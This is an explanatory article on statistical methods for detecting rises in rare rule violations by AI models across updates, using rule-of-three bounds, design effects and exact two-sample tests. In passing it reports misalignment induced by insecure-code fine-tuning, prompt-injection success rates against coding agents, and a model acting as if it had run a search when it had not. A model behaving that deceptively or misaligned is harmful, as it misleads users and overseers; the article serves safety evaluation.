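# Detecting changes in rare value violations in AI models

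## What a rare violation rate is and what counts as a change in it

Companies that build AI models write rules for how a model should behave. For example, a chatbot should refuse to help someone build a bomb, and a coding agent should leave alone files it wasn't asked to touch. A *violation* is one response or action that breaks such a rule. In ordinary use violations can be rare, perhaps one in a thousand interactions or one in a hundred thousand, depending on the rule. But developers update their models often, and an update can unintentionally multiply that rate. Such a change is hard to detect statistically because a test set of ordinary size may produce no violations either before or after the update.

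A *version* is the model between two updates. Its *violation rate* is the share of interactions that contain a violation, and the *rate ratio* is the new version's violation rate divided by the old version's. A violation rate depends on the mix of inputs. The mix in real use is the *deployment distribution*, which can be quite different from a test set. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) compared the prompts of two well-known safety test sets with 9,089 real user queries and found that the test prompts resembled one another at least three times as closely as they resembled the queries.

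If an update raises the rate at which a chatbot complies with harmful requests from 1 to 5 per 1,000 interactions, the rate ratio is 5. At a million interactions a day, the number of daily harmful answers rises from 1,000 to 5,000. Both versions behave properly more than 99% of the time, so a person trying them side by side would probably not notice the difference.

A test of 500 prompts is not much better. If the prompts come from the deployment distribution and each version answers every prompt once, the old version will commit 0.5 violations on average and the new one 2.5. About 8% of the time, the new version will answer all 500 prompts without a violation.

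Five hundred prompts is a realistic size for a test suite. The eight suites that Kaur examined have between 250 and 2,100 prompts; the widely cited AdvBench has 520 and HarmBench has 400. For its July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5 (the safety report that accompanies the model), Anthropic used 300 rule-breaking requests about elections. Four of the five models it tested without a system prompt scored 100%. A model that complied with 5 in 1,000 such requests would still have a 22% chance of scoring 100% if it were asked 300 of them once each.

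### How much the count varies by chance

If the prompts are independent, so that the outcome on one carries no information about the outcome on another, the number of violations follows the binomial distribution. The probability of exactly k violations in n prompts at violation rate p is

C(n, k) × p^k × (1 − p)^(n − k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to pick which k of the n prompts fail. For rare events the Poisson distribution gives almost the same answer from a single number, the expected count λ = n × p. The probability of k violations is then e^(−λ) × λ^k / k!. For a clean run by the new version the binomial formula gives 8.16% and the Poisson formula 8.21%. The Poisson form also makes plain what governs precision. Its standard deviation is √λ, so the relative error of a measured rate is about 1/√λ, and it depends on how many violations the testers can expect to find, however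 many prompts it takes to find them.

| Violations in 500 prompts | Old version (1 per 1,000) | New version (5 per 1,000) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60.6% | 8.2% |
| 1 | 30.3% | 20.5% |
| 2 | 7.6% | 25.7% |
| 3 | 1.3% | 21.4% |
| 4 or more | 0.2% | 24.2% |

The two columns overlap a good deal. Suppose the developer knows the old rate and raises an alarm at three or more violations. If the update changed nothing, the test raises a false alarm less than 2% of the time. If the rate rose to 5 per 1,000, the test detects the change only 46% of the time. This 46% is the test's *power*, the probability that it detects a real change of a given size. Lowering the threshold to two violations raises the power to 71%, but it also raises the false alarm rate to 9%. That is too high for a test at the usual 95% *confidence level*, which allows false alarms at most 5% of the time over many repetitions when nothing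 has changed.

Kaur calculated the power of eight real test suites to detect a drop in the violation rate from 1% to 0.5% when neither rate is known in advance. A suite the size of AdvBench has 22.6% power, and none of the eight reaches the usual target of 80%.

A change in the count is weak evidence of a change in the rate, because two runs of the old version on fresh sets of 500 prompts will produce different counts more than half the time. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) discusses a study in which misalignment rises from 0.4% to 0.9%, and argues that nobody can interpret the rise without knowing how much two runs of an unchanged model would differ. A change here means a difference between the underlying rates of two versions on the same mix of inputs, under the same rule and the same way of judging answers. If users start sending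 more dangerous requests, the daily number of violations goes up even though the model has not changed.

### Responses, conversations and users

A rate of 1 per 1,000 means little without a unit. In the running example, the unit is one assistant turn, meaning one reply by the model. If a conversation has ten such turns and violations occur independently, the chance that it contains at least one violation is 1 − 0.999^10, or about 1.0%, with the old version and 4.9% with the new one. For a user who receives 200 replies in a month, the chance of at least one violation is 18% with the old version and 63% with the new one. The same update therefore has a rate ratio of 5 when measured per reply but 3.5 when measured per user per month, because a user with six violations counts only once.

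The conversion also depends on whether violations cluster within conversations. If an affected conversation typically contains five violations, the old version's rate per conversation is 0.2%, not 1.0%.

Real traffic also has no fixed ratio between per-message and per-user rates. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) gives both kinds of estimate for signs of distress in users, which are not violations by the model but are about as rare. Possible signs of psychosis or mania appeared in 0.01% of messages and among 0.07% of users active in a given week, a ratio of seven. For heightened emotional attachment to the chatbot, the figures were 0.03% and 0.15%, a ratio of five.

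The apparent size of an improvement can also depend on the unit counted. In another test in Anthropic's system card, an automated attacker tried to slip malicious instructions into the material that a coding agent reads, with 200 attempts at each of 40 scenarios. Against Claude Opus 5 with extended reasoning, 0.56% of attempts succeeded, and at least one attempt succeeded in 13 of the 40 scenarios. For its predecessor, Opus 4.8, the figures were 7.03% and 23 of 40. The newer model is more than twelve times as robust by attempts but less than twice as robust by scenarios. Both comparisons are correct, but the first measures how often an attack works and the second measures how many scenarios a persistent attacker eventually breaks.

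A violation rate is ambiguous when its numerator and denominator count different units. Kaur found an example in Anthropic's older model card for Claude 2, where 4 of 328 prompts produced a response worse than a standard refusal. The 95% confidence interval for the rate per prompt is 0.33% to 3.09%. But the model had answered each prompt five times, for 1,640 responses in all, and the card did not give the number of bad responses. Each of the four prompts could have produced between one and five, so the rate per response could be anywhere from 0.24% to 1.2%. A claim about deployment needs the rate per response, because users receive responses. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by reporting violations in ChatGPT traffic per 100,000 assistant turns.

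### Dangerous prompts and unlucky answers

Language models choose their words partly at random, so the same prompt can get a refusal on one occasion and instructions on the next. The *prompt-level risk* is the probability that a model violates when it answers one fixed prompt repeatedly. The violation rate is the average of this risk over the deployment distribution:

violation rate = sum over all prompts of (share of the prompt in real use × its prompt-level risk).

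A violation rate can be low because few prompts are dangerous, or because dangerous prompts only occasionally lead to a violation. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) draw this distinction in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*. They object that most safety testing varies the prompts but samples only one or a few answers to each, although some prompts yield a harmful answer only after 10,000 or more tries.

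Prompts that produce a violation on some tries but not others are common, at least in small models. In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2025) gave 876 harmful prompts to four open models of 7 to 12 billion parameters. Each model got each prompt 20 times, once for each combination of five random seeds and four temperatures (temperature controls how random the wording is). An AI judge labelled every answer as a refusal, a partial answer or full compliance. Depending on the model, 18% to 28% of the prompts got more than one label. Some of this variation is measurement noise, because 5% to 12% of prompts changed label even at temperature zero, where a model should always pick its most likely words. Larsen attributes those changes to hardware effects and an inconsistent judge. At the highest temperature, the share rose to between 13% and 24%, so much of the variation comes from the models'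 own randomness.

In the running example, the new version's rate of 5 per 1,000 could mean that 1 prompt in 200 fails every time, that 1 prompt in 100 fails half the time, or that every prompt fails once in 200 answers. A test that takes one answer per prompt cannot distinguish these cases and doesn't need to, because the same binomial formula applies to all of them. The difference matters when testers ask each prompt many times to get more answers from a small set.

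### Why 500 prompts times 20 is not 10,000

Repeating each of the 500 prompts 20 times produces 10,000 answers, but these are not 10,000 independent trials. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) explains that answers to the same prompt share its difficulty, its topic and any influence it has on the model. If the model always fails on a prompt, a second answer adds no information. Treating the answers as independent can make error bars too narrow by a factor of up to √20, about 4.5.

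Survey statisticians met the same problem long ago, when they interviewed several people in each household or village. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) credits the standard remedy to Kish's work of 1965. The *design effect* is the actual variance of an estimate divided by the variance it would have with independent samples. When every prompt gets the same number of answers, m, it is approximately

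1 + (m − 1)ρ.

Here ρ is the intraclass correlation, the part of the total variance that lies between prompts and not between answers to the same prompt. It is 0 if all prompts carry the same risk and 1 if each prompt either always fails or never does. Dividing the number of answers by the design effect gives the *effective sample size*, the number of independent, equally weighted samples that would give the same precision. With 10,000 answers from the new version, the three situations come out very differently:

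| How the 5 per 1,000 arises | ρ | Design effect | Effective sample size | Chance of no violations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 prompt in 200 fails every time | 1 | 20 | 500 | 8% |
| 1 prompt in 100 fails half the time | 0.50 | 10.5 | about 960 | 0.7% |
| Every prompt fails once in 200 answers | 0 | 1 | 10,000 | practically zero |

In the top row the testers have paid for twenty times as many answers and are exactly where they were with 500.

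*Who Gets Named* (2026), a study of which people language models mention in their answers and not a safety test, measured a ρ of 0.258 with 20 answers per prompt. The design effect was 1 + 19 × 0.258 = 5.90, so 2,400 answers carried as much information as 407 independent ones. Kaplan, using paraphrases of the same questions, found design effects between 0.9 and 3.0. The largest came from the comparison in which harmful training had changed the model's behaviour most, so a design effect measured on a well-behaved old version may be too low for a new version that behaves worse.

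The formula corrects only a variance, and Kaur warns that putting the effective sample size into the binomial formula is a rough substitute for a model in which the risk itself varies from prompt to prompt. It also applies only to estimates of one version's rate. If both versions answer the same prompts, the prompts' peculiarities affect both rates and partly cancel, so *Who Gets Named* leaves the correction out when it compares models. But money spent on new prompts nearly always improves an estimate of the deployment rate more than money spent on repetitions. Miller's *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) brought the related method of clustered standard errors to language model testing.

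### Evidence that training moves rare rates

The jump from 1 to 5 per 1,000 is invented, but a similar one has been measured. In the 2025 paper *The devil in the details*, Dickson fine-tuned nine open models, giving them a short course of extra training on computer code with security holes. Kaplan reports that misaligned answers rose from 0.7 per 1,000 without that training to 6.8 per 1,000 with it, a rate ratio of nearly ten. A 500-prompt test would still find no misaligned answers from these models about 3% of the time. The fine-tuned models' rate doubled when the prompts asked for answers in a structured data format.

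An average over nine models can hide large differences between them. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) repeated this kind of training on 12 open models, with two random seeds each, and scored how well aligned the answers were. It found a consistent effect in only two models, DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B. Training on insecure code is also not a routine update. Dickson's result is good evidence that training can multiply a rare rate, but it doesn't show how often ordinary updates do so.

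Later training can also lower a raised rate without eliminating it. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-4o on insecure code and then on 10,000 examples of harmless, helpful conversation. The resulting model gave misaligned answers to standard questions about 0.1% of the time. The rate was 0.41% when the model was instructed to format its answer as a piece of code, compared with 0% for GPT-4o without the extra training. The test used eight questions, with 100 answers to each from three training runs, so 0.41% is about ten answers. In the checkpoint shown in detail, the misaligned answers came from two of the eight questions. The design effect must therefore be large, and the exact ratio is not very reliable.

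Violation rates can also fall. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra describes a simulation on more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, where the new model drew roughly half as many flags for more serious misaligned behaviour as its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. A halving is stronger evidence of a real change when there are more flags. If two runs of an unchanged version drew 12 flags in total, the flags would split 4 to 8 or more unevenly about 39% of the time. With 1,200 flags, a split of 400 to 800 would almost never happen by chance.

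## What a test with no violations rules out

Many safety tests find no violations. Such a result makes a high violation rate implausible, though it does not prove that the rate is zero. A model with a 10% violation rate, for example, would almost never produce 500 answers without a violation. The *zero-event bound* is the highest violation rate still compatible, at a stated confidence level, with seeing no violations.

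### The rule of three

If a model's violation rate is p and its answers are independent, the probability of n clean answers is (1 − p)^n, which shrinks as p grows. The 95% bound is the rate at which this probability has shrunk to 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

If a model commits no violations in n independent trials, the 95% upper bound on its violation rate is the value of p that solves (1 − p)^n = 0.05. Any higher rate would produce a clean run less than one time in 20. Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = −2.996, and for small p, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p. The bound is therefore about 3/n, which statisticians call the *rule of three*. For 99% confidence, the 3 becomes 4.6.

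After 500 clean answers, the exact upper bound on the violation rate is 5.97 per 1,000, so the developer in the running example cannot exclude a rate of 5 per 1,000. The developer would need 598 clean answers to exclude that rate, 2,995 to put the rate below 1 per 1,000, and 299,572 to put it below 1 per 100,000.

Some authors use a two-sided interval, which splits the 5% between an upper and a lower limit even though the lower limit here is zero. Kaur notes that the upper bound is then 1 − 0.025^(1/n), or about 3.7/n. For 500 answers with no violations, this gives 7.4 per 1,000 instead of the one-sided 6.0, so anyone publishing a bound should say which kind of interval they used.

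The rule came to AI from medicine. Nobody knows who invented it, but medical authors discussed it as early as 1975, according to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, an article on drug safety. James Hanley and Abby Lippman-Hand gave the best-known account in *If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?*, published in the *Journal of the American Medical Association* in 1983. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) repeated the rule in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommending 3/n for samples of more than 30. They were writing for fellow surgeons, some of whom were claiming zero deaths or even zero complications from the new endoscopic operations.

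Smaller samples need the exact formula, and their bounds are very loose. *No Task Fails Every Time* (2026) tested AI agents on administrative tasks such as closing a case or onboarding an account. It used the label "no damage observed" when an agent completed all eight runs of a task harmlessly, which gives an exact two-sided upper limit of 36.9% on the risk of damage. One agent did damage in 4 of 16 runs of a change-request task, or 25%. If the true risk were 25%, eight runs would all be harmless 10% of the time.

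The bound applies only to the mix of prompts the testers used. Kaur points out that without some assumption linking the test to real use, a clean test places no upper limit on the violation rate in deployment, because the model could fail on a kind of request that is common in use but almost absent from the test. The bound also assumes that answers are independent, so repeated answers to the same prompt do not count in full, and that the judge misses no violations.

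### Zeros without a denominator

Readers can calculate the bound if a developer publishes the number of trials. Singh (2026), in *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries*, searched safety documents from January 2025 to August 2026 for one claim of zero or near-zero results from each of eight developers. Three of the claims give counts. OpenAI's o3-mini succeeded in 0 of 10 attempts at a task involving the protein-structure program AlphaFold, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved 0 of 4 reverse-engineering challenges, and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro solved 0 of 13 hacking challenges. These tests measure dangerous skills rather than values, but the bound is calculated the same way. If o3-mini's ten attempts were independent, the upper bound on its success rate for that task is 26%.

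Amazon, xAI, Meta and Microsoft give no denominators for their claims. Of the four, only Microsoft reports a literal zero, a 0% "defect rate" for self-harm in the small model Phi-4-Mini. Singh notes that 0% may not mean that no violation occurred, because Microsoft gives neither a denominator nor a rounding convention. If Microsoft rounded to whole percentages, 0% could mean any rate below 5 per 1,000. Singh found no qualifying document for Mistral, the eighth developer.

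This small audit does not measure how common the practice is. Singh picked the earliest document that met the criteria, preferring those that gave a count, and a developer who left out the denominator in one claim may have given it in others. The counts are also not comparable, because Anthropic's 4 is a number of challenges, each with 30 tries, while OpenAI's 10 is a number of attempts at one task.

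### One, two or three violations

The textbook confidence interval is the observed rate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. With zero violations, the estimated standard error is also zero, so the interval shrinks to a single point. *Safety evaluation and confidence intervals* (Jovanovic and Zalenski, 1997) warned emergency physicians that such approximate methods do not work when no adverse events have occurred.

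Clopper and Pearson's exact method, published in 1934, works for any number of violations. The upper limit after k violations is the rate at which the probability of seeing k or fewer would be 5%. For k = 0, this is the zero-event bound. The table gives the one-sided 95% upper limit for a test of 500 answers, followed by the number of answers needed to bring that limit below 5 per 1,000 with k violations. The last column gives the probability that the old version, with a rate of 1 per 1,000, would pass a test of that length if up to k violations were allowed.

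| Violations | Upper limit after 500 answers (per 1,000) | Answers that put the rate below 5 per 1,000 | Chance that the old version passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.0 | 598 | 55% |
| 1 | 9.5 | 947 | 76% |
| 2 | 12.5 | 1,258 | 87% |
| 3 | 15.4 | 1,549 | 93% |

A version with 5 violations per 1,000 passes each of the four tests at most 5% of the time. But a test that allows no violations also fails the old version 45% of the time. If 1 per 1,000 is acceptable, the longer test that allows three violations is much less likely to fail a good model.

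Testers must choose the row before they start. If they begin with 598 answers and move down a row each time they find a violation, a bad version gets several chances to pass, so its total chance of passing exceeds 5%.

### How much the prior decides

A Bayesian analysis calculates how probable each violation rate is, given the data. It needs a prior, a distribution that describes what the tester believed about the rate before the test. Statisticians often choose a beta distribution, written Beta(*a*, *b*), because observing *k* violations in *n* answers updates it to Beta(*a* + *k*, *b* + *n* − *k*). The prior has the same effect as having already seen *a* violations in *a* + *b* answers. Statisticians can express ignorance with the uniform prior, Beta(1, 1), which treats all rates as equally likely, or the Jeffreys prior, Beta(½, ½), which puts more weight near 0% and 100%.

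After 500 answers with no violations, the rate is below 5.96 per 1,000 with 95% probability under the uniform prior, and below 3.8 per 1,000 under the Jeffreys prior. A tester using the Jeffreys prior can therefore exclude a rate of 5 per 1,000, while one using the uniform prior cannot, even though both priors are meant to represent ignorance. The Jeffreys prior in effect adds half a violation to the count, so the choice of prior matters less once a test finds some violations. With three in 500 answers, the Jeffreys limit is 14.0 per 1,000, only 9% below the Clopper-Pearson limit.

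Point estimates also depend on the prior. Williams and colleagues use the Jeffreys average, (k + ½)/(n + 1), so that their forecasts are never exactly zero. For 500 samples with no violations, this gives an estimate of 1.0 per 1,000. The uniform prior gives (k + 1)/(n + 2), which is 2.0 per 1,000. They prefer the Jeffreys prior because it adds half as many imaginary observations.

Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems*, object to both priors because each gives a 50% probability to rates above one half, which is absurd for a rare event. They use an example from Hanley and Lippman-Hand, in which a contrast agent for X-rays causes a serious reaction in 1.5 patients per 1,000, and a new agent has caused none in 167 patients. The rule of three gives an upper limit of 18 per 1,000 for the new agent's risk. Winkler and colleagues instead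 use a prior whose average equals the old agent's risk, with a 95% probability that the new risk is less than five times the old one. Their upper limit is 1.1 per 1,000.

The prior makes a fivefold rise unlikely before any patient receives the drug. That may be reasonable for a drug, but a developer who copied the prior would be largely assuming an answer to what they want to find out, whether the rate has risen fivefold. Training on insecure code raised one rare rate nearly tenfold. A prior based on how much earlier updates changed the rate would be easier to defend than one centred on no change.

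Winkler and colleagues also object that a cautious bound can mislead when used as an estimate. The newborn daughter of one of the three researchers was the first baby to test positive in a screening programme for rare genetic disorders, after about 13,000 correct negatives. Using the rule-of-three bound as the test's false positive rate gave a probability of about 2% that she had the disorder, while using the average rate under the researchers' prior gave about 5%. The bound was cautious about the test because it assumed a higher false positive rate, but this made the disorder look less likely.

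### How often a bad model passes

Kaur uses the term *false certification* for the case in which a model with a given violation rate passes a test without a violation. Its probability is (1 − p)^n. A model that violates once per 1,000 answers passes StrongREJECT, a public suite of 313 prompts, 73.1% of the time, and the 520 prompts of AdvBench 59.4% of the time. These calculations assume that the model has the stated rate on the suite's own prompts. Kaur's results for other sizes show how quickly a test loses its grip as violations become rarer:

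| True violation rate | 250 prompts | 520 prompts | 2,100 prompts | 10,000 prompts | 100,000 prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 8.1% | 0.5% | <0.1% | <0.1% | <0.1% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 77.9% | 59.4% | 12.2% | <0.1% | <0.1% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 97.5% | 94.9% | 81.1% | 36.8% | <0.1% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 99.8% | 99.5% | 97.9% | 90.5% | 36.8% |

A suite of 2,100 prompts, the largest that Kaur examined, is more than large enough to detect violations that occur at a rate of 1 in 100, but it would probably produce none if the rate were 1 in 10,000.

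The 59.4% figure is the probability of a clean AdvBench score if the violation rate is 1 per 1,000, not the probability that a model with a clean score is bad. Judging the model also requires the probability of a clean score if the rate is acceptable.

### The weight of a clean result

The *likelihood ratio* of a clean result compares those two probabilities:

likelihood ratio = [(1 − high rate) / (1 − low rate)]^n.

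Multiplying the odds that the model has the high rate by this ratio gives the odds after the test. A ratio near 0 is strong evidence for the low rate, and a ratio of 1 is no evidence either way. In the running example, the two probabilities for 500 prompts are 8.2% and 60.6%, so the ratio is 0.13. Someone who thought the two rates equally likely before the test should now give the high rate a probability of 12%. The clean run is therefore considerable evidence for the low rate, even though it doesn't exclude 5 per 1,000 at 95% confidence.

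Kaur's example compares a violation rate of 1 per 1,000 with half that rate, using 520 prompts. A test with no violations is 0.77 times as likely under the higher rate as under the lower one. If the two rates were equally probable before the test, this result lowers the probability of the higher rate only from 50% to 44%.

A test with no violations is weaker evidence against a suspected violation rate when that rate is lower, even if the rate it is compared with is proportionally lower too. For rare violations, the likelihood ratio is approximately e^(−d), where d is the difference between the numbers of violations expected at the two rates. In 500 prompts, rates of 5 and 1 per 1,000 give expected counts of 2.5 and 0.5, so d is 2 and the ratio is 0.13. Rates of 5 and 1 per 100,000 give expected counts of 0.025 and 0.005, so the ratio is 0.98. A model with either of these lower rates would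 almost certainly show no violations, so the result hardly distinguishes them.

How much evidence is enough depends on how bad each kind of mistake would be. Kaur imagines a regulator who considers releasing an unsafe model 100 times as bad as an unnecessary delay, and who starts from even odds. This regulator needs a likelihood ratio of 0.01. Distinguishing a rate of 5 per 1,000 from 1 per 1,000 to that standard takes 1,148 answers with no violations. Distinguishing a rate from half that rate takes 9,204 if the higher rate is 1 per 1,000, and 92,097 if it is 1 per 10,000. If developers can run at most 100,000 prompts, a test with no violations cannot halve the odds that the model has the higher rate rather than half of it when the higher rate is below about 1.4 per 100,000. Kaur argues that for violations that rare, developers should look for other kinds of evidence instead of asking for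 bigger test sets.

A single violation can be evidence for either the higher or the lower rate, depending on which rates are compared. In 500 prompts, exactly one violation is more probable at 1 per 1,000 (30.3%) than at 5 per 1,000 (20.5%), so it slightly favours the lower rate. In Kaur's comparison of 1 and 0.5 per 1,000, where both versions would most likely pass, one violation favours the higher rate with a likelihood ratio of 1.54, which is stronger evidence than a run with no violations gives for the lower rate.

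The same formula applies to *red teaming*, in which people or programs search for inputs that break the model. Suppose a campaign would break an unsafe model 90% of the time and an acceptable one 10% of the time. A campaign that fails to break the model then has a likelihood ratio of 0.11, which is as much evidence as about 4,400 clean prompts provide when comparing violation rates of 1 and 0.5 per 1,000. If the campaign would also break an acceptable model 85% of the time, the ratio is only 0.67. Kaur invented these rates for illustration. Measuring how often a campaign breaks an unsafe model requires a reference model with a known flaw. Kaur found that developers often build such models but hardly ever publish how often their red teams break them. The hundreds of prompts in a campaign count as one trial because each depends on the answers to earlier ones.

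### Violations that nobody has thought of

All these bounds concern a written rule and a judge who checks for violations of it. An update can also introduce a kind of misbehaviour that nobody has listed. For their study of replayed conversations, Williams and colleagues worked out how common a new kind could be without their audit finding it. The audit searches a large sample of conversations for unfamiliar misbehaviour, and they assumed that it finds every new kind that occurs at least 10 times in the sample. They also assumed that there are at most 10 new kinds, and they accepted a 5% risk of missing any of them.

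Their detection threshold θ is the smallest rate for which

P(fewer than 10 occurrences in N items at rate θ) ≤ 0.05 / 10.

Dividing by 10 splits the 5% risk equally among the 10 possible kinds. Each is allowed at most a 0.5% probability of being missed, so the probability that at least one is missed is at most 5%. The expected count has to be 20 for the probability of an actual count below 10 to drop to 0.5%. With an expected count of 10, the actual count would be below 10 almost half the time. The sample contained about 700,000 items, and 20 in 700,000 is 2.86 per 100,000.

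The audit of GPT-5.4's real traffic found no new kind of misbehaviour. If the assumptions hold, any kind it missed occurs less than 2.86 times per 100,000 assistant turns. At a million turns a day, a missed kind could still occur 28 times a day.

The number of kinds of violation must be capped, though the particular cap may look arbitrary. A kind with an expected count of 3 has a 5% chance of not appearing at all, so if there were 100 such kinds, about five would be missing from the sample. Colombi, Beraha and colleagues (2026) study this problem for mutations and animal species in *Confidence intervals for maximum unseen probabilities, with application to sequential sampling design*. For M possible kinds, the rule of three becomes ln(M/0.05)/n. They prove that if the number of kinds is unlimited, no bound that depends only on the sample size and the confidence level can be valid, although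 bounds that also use the observed counts can be. The exact cap matters much less than having one, since allowing 100 new kinds instead of 10 would raise the threshold only from 2.9 to 3.4 per 100,000.

The weaker assumption is that the audit notices any kind of misbehaviour that occurs 10 times. If it recognised only half of the occurrences and needed to recognise 10 to notice a pattern, the threshold would double to 5.7 per 100,000. If a model hid some kind of misbehaviour so well that the audit never recognised it, no sample would be large enough to reveal it. There is little evidence for the assumption. In a retrospective test, the audit found one new behaviour, in which GPT-5.1 used its browser as a calculator while acting as if it had run a search. Williams and colleagues call this limited evidence because it concerns a single, fairly common behaviour.

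### Why two clean tests do not show that nothing changed

If the old and new versions each answer 500 prompts without a violation, the update may still have raised the violation rate. The new version's rate could be as high as 5.97 per 1,000 and the old version's could be practically zero, so the rate could have risen by up to about 6 per 1,000, or 3/n in general for n prompts per version. That is more than the rise in the running example, which would produce no violations in either test about 5% of the time.

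Two tests with no violations put no upper limit on the ratio of the new rate to the old. A rise from 1 per 100,000 to 5 per 1,000 is a factor of 500, and both tests would still find no violations 8% of the time. Larger tests lower the limit on the absolute rise, to 0.3 per 1,000 with 10,000 clean answers from each version. They still don't limit the ratio, because no number of clean answers can show that the old rate was above zero.

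Comparing the two bounds does not help either. If the old version produced 5,000 answers without a violation and the new one 500, their bounds are 0.6 and 6.0 per 1,000. The new version looks ten times worse only because its test was shorter. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* warns that using the rule of three to compare two treatments can lead to incoherent judgements, and that combining several bounds compounds its pessimism.

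The comparison is easier if the old rate is well known from long experience. If the old rate is 1 per 1,000, a clean run of 500 answers by the new version limits the rise to a factor of six, and a clean run of 598 limits it to a factor of five. Ruling out a doubling takes 1,497 clean answers in a row, which a version with an unchanged rate would produce only 22% of the time.

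## Testing whether the rate has risen, and how many samples that takes

Once at least one version has committed violations, testers can compare the two versions' counts. The simplest test needs only coin-toss probabilities.

Suppose both versions answer the same number of prompts from the same mix, and together they commit k violations. If the update changed nothing, each violation is equally likely to have come from either version. The number from the new version then follows Binomial(k, 1/2), like the number of heads in k tosses of a fair coin. The *conditional test* calculates the probability that chance alone would give the new version at least as many of the k violations as it had, which is called the *p-value*. By convention, a result is significant if the p-value is at most 5%.

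The test takes the total k as given, hence its name. *Breaking hypothesis testing for failure rates* (2020) explains that this removes the unknown underlying rate from the calculation, so the same test works whether violations occur once in a hundred answers or once in a million.

If the old version had no violations and the new one had x, the p-value is (1/2)^x. Four violations give 6.25% and five give 3.1%, so the new version needs five. This is a *one-sided* test, which checks only for a rise. A *two-sided* test also checks for a fall, which doubles the p-value and raises the requirement to six. The table shows how many violations the new version needs for other counts in the old version.

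| Violations by the old version | New version needs, one-sided 5% | New version needs, two-sided 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 6 |
| 1 | 7 | 8 |
| 2 | 9 | 10 |
| 3 | 10 | 12 |
| 5 | 13 | 15 |
| 10 | 20 | 23 |

With 500 prompts per version, the new version in the running example will rarely produce five violations. The one-sided test detects the fivefold rise only 7% of the time, and the two-sided test less than 3% of the time.

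If the new version answered n₁ prompts and the old one n₀, the probability 1/2 becomes n₁/(n₁ + n₀). Suppose the old version had no violations in 2,000 answers and the new one had two in 500. If the rate hasn't changed, each violation had a one-in-five chance of coming from the new version, so the one-sided p-value is (1/5)², or 4%. Two violations are enough here because the old version gave four times as many answers without a violation.

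### Fisher's test and its competitors

Most statistics packages offer *Fisher's exact test*. Like the coin-toss calculation, it treats the total number of violations as fixed, but it uses the hypergeometric distribution, which accounts for each answer containing at most one violation. The difference is negligible when violations are rare. If one set of 500 answers has no violations and another set of 500 has five, Fisher's one-sided p-value is 3.09%, compared with 3.13% from the coin-toss calculation.

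Fisher's test is *conservative*, meaning that its real false alarm rate is lower than the stated 5%. This also makes it more likely to miss real changes. *Elucidating the Foundations of Statistical Inference with 2 x 2 Tables* attributes the low false alarm rate mainly to discreteness. With five violations in total, a five-to-none split has a p-value of 3.1% and a four-to-one split has 18.75%, with no possible values in between, so the false alarm rate is 3.1% rather than 5%. With four violations or fewer, no split is significant and the false alarm rate is zero. If two runs of an unchanged old version answer 500 prompts each, the one-sided test raises a false alarm in about one in 10,000 comparisons, compared with the one in 20 that a 5% rate would allow.

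*Unconditional* tests recover some of the lost power by treating the total as random, which allows many more possible outcomes. *Boschloo's test* calculates Fisher's p-value for every possible pair of counts, then finds the probability that an unchanged model would produce one as small as the observed value. This probability depends on the unknown common rate, so the test uses the highest probability over all possible rates. *Practical Valid Inferences for the Two-Sample Binomial Problem* (Fay and Hunsberger, 2019) explains that Boschloo's test is uniformly more powerful than Fisher's and still keeps false alarms below the stated level.

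The gain can be small for rare violations, because the worst case is taken over all possible shared rates, including implausibly high ones. With no violations in one set of 500 answers and four in another, the one-sided Boschloo p-value is still just over 5%, and the worst case occurs at shared rates close to one half. Berger and Boos proposed searching only the rates inside a very wide confidence interval for the shared rate and adding the interval's small error probability to the p-value. With a 99.9% interval, the same counts give a p-value of about 4%, which is significant at the 5% level.

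In *An integer programming-based approach to construct exact two-sample binomial tests*, Baas, Racah and colleagues (2025) found that with 150 people per group and true rates of 1% and 7%, Fisher's test detects the difference 70% of the time, compared with 80% for the best unconditional tests. Their own test maximises average power but takes up to two hours to compute for 300 participants, so it is impractical for thousands of model answers. For large samples, they recommend a modified Fisher's test with the *mid-p value* if the user can accept a false-alarm rate slightly above the chosen limit.

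The mid-p value counts only half the probability of the observed result, plus the full probability of anything more extreme. With no violations before and four after, this lowers the one-sided p-value from 6.25% to 3.1%. Mid-p tests do not guarantee a false alarm rate below 5%, but Fay and Hunsberger cite a study of 3,125 combinations of sample size and rate in which the false alarm rate typically stayed within 5% in 90% to 95% of cases. Krishnamoorthy and Thomson (2004), in *A more powerful test for comparing two Poisson means*, make a similar compromise by estimating the common rate from the data instead of searching for the worst case. They found their test more powerful than the conditional test, with a false alarm rate that seldom exceeded the stated level.

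For most model comparisons, the mid-p version is a sensible default because it needs no special software and loses little power. A developer who has to guarantee the false alarm rate can use Fisher's test or the Berger-Boos version.

### A confidence interval for the rate ratio

A p-value gives no idea of how much the rate has risen. The same binomial distribution gives an interval for the rate ratio R. With equal samples, a violation comes from the new version with probability

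s = R / (R + 1), so R = s / (1 − s).

Testers can therefore calculate a Clopper-Pearson interval for the share s and convert both ends. With unequal samples, they multiply the result by n₀/n₁.

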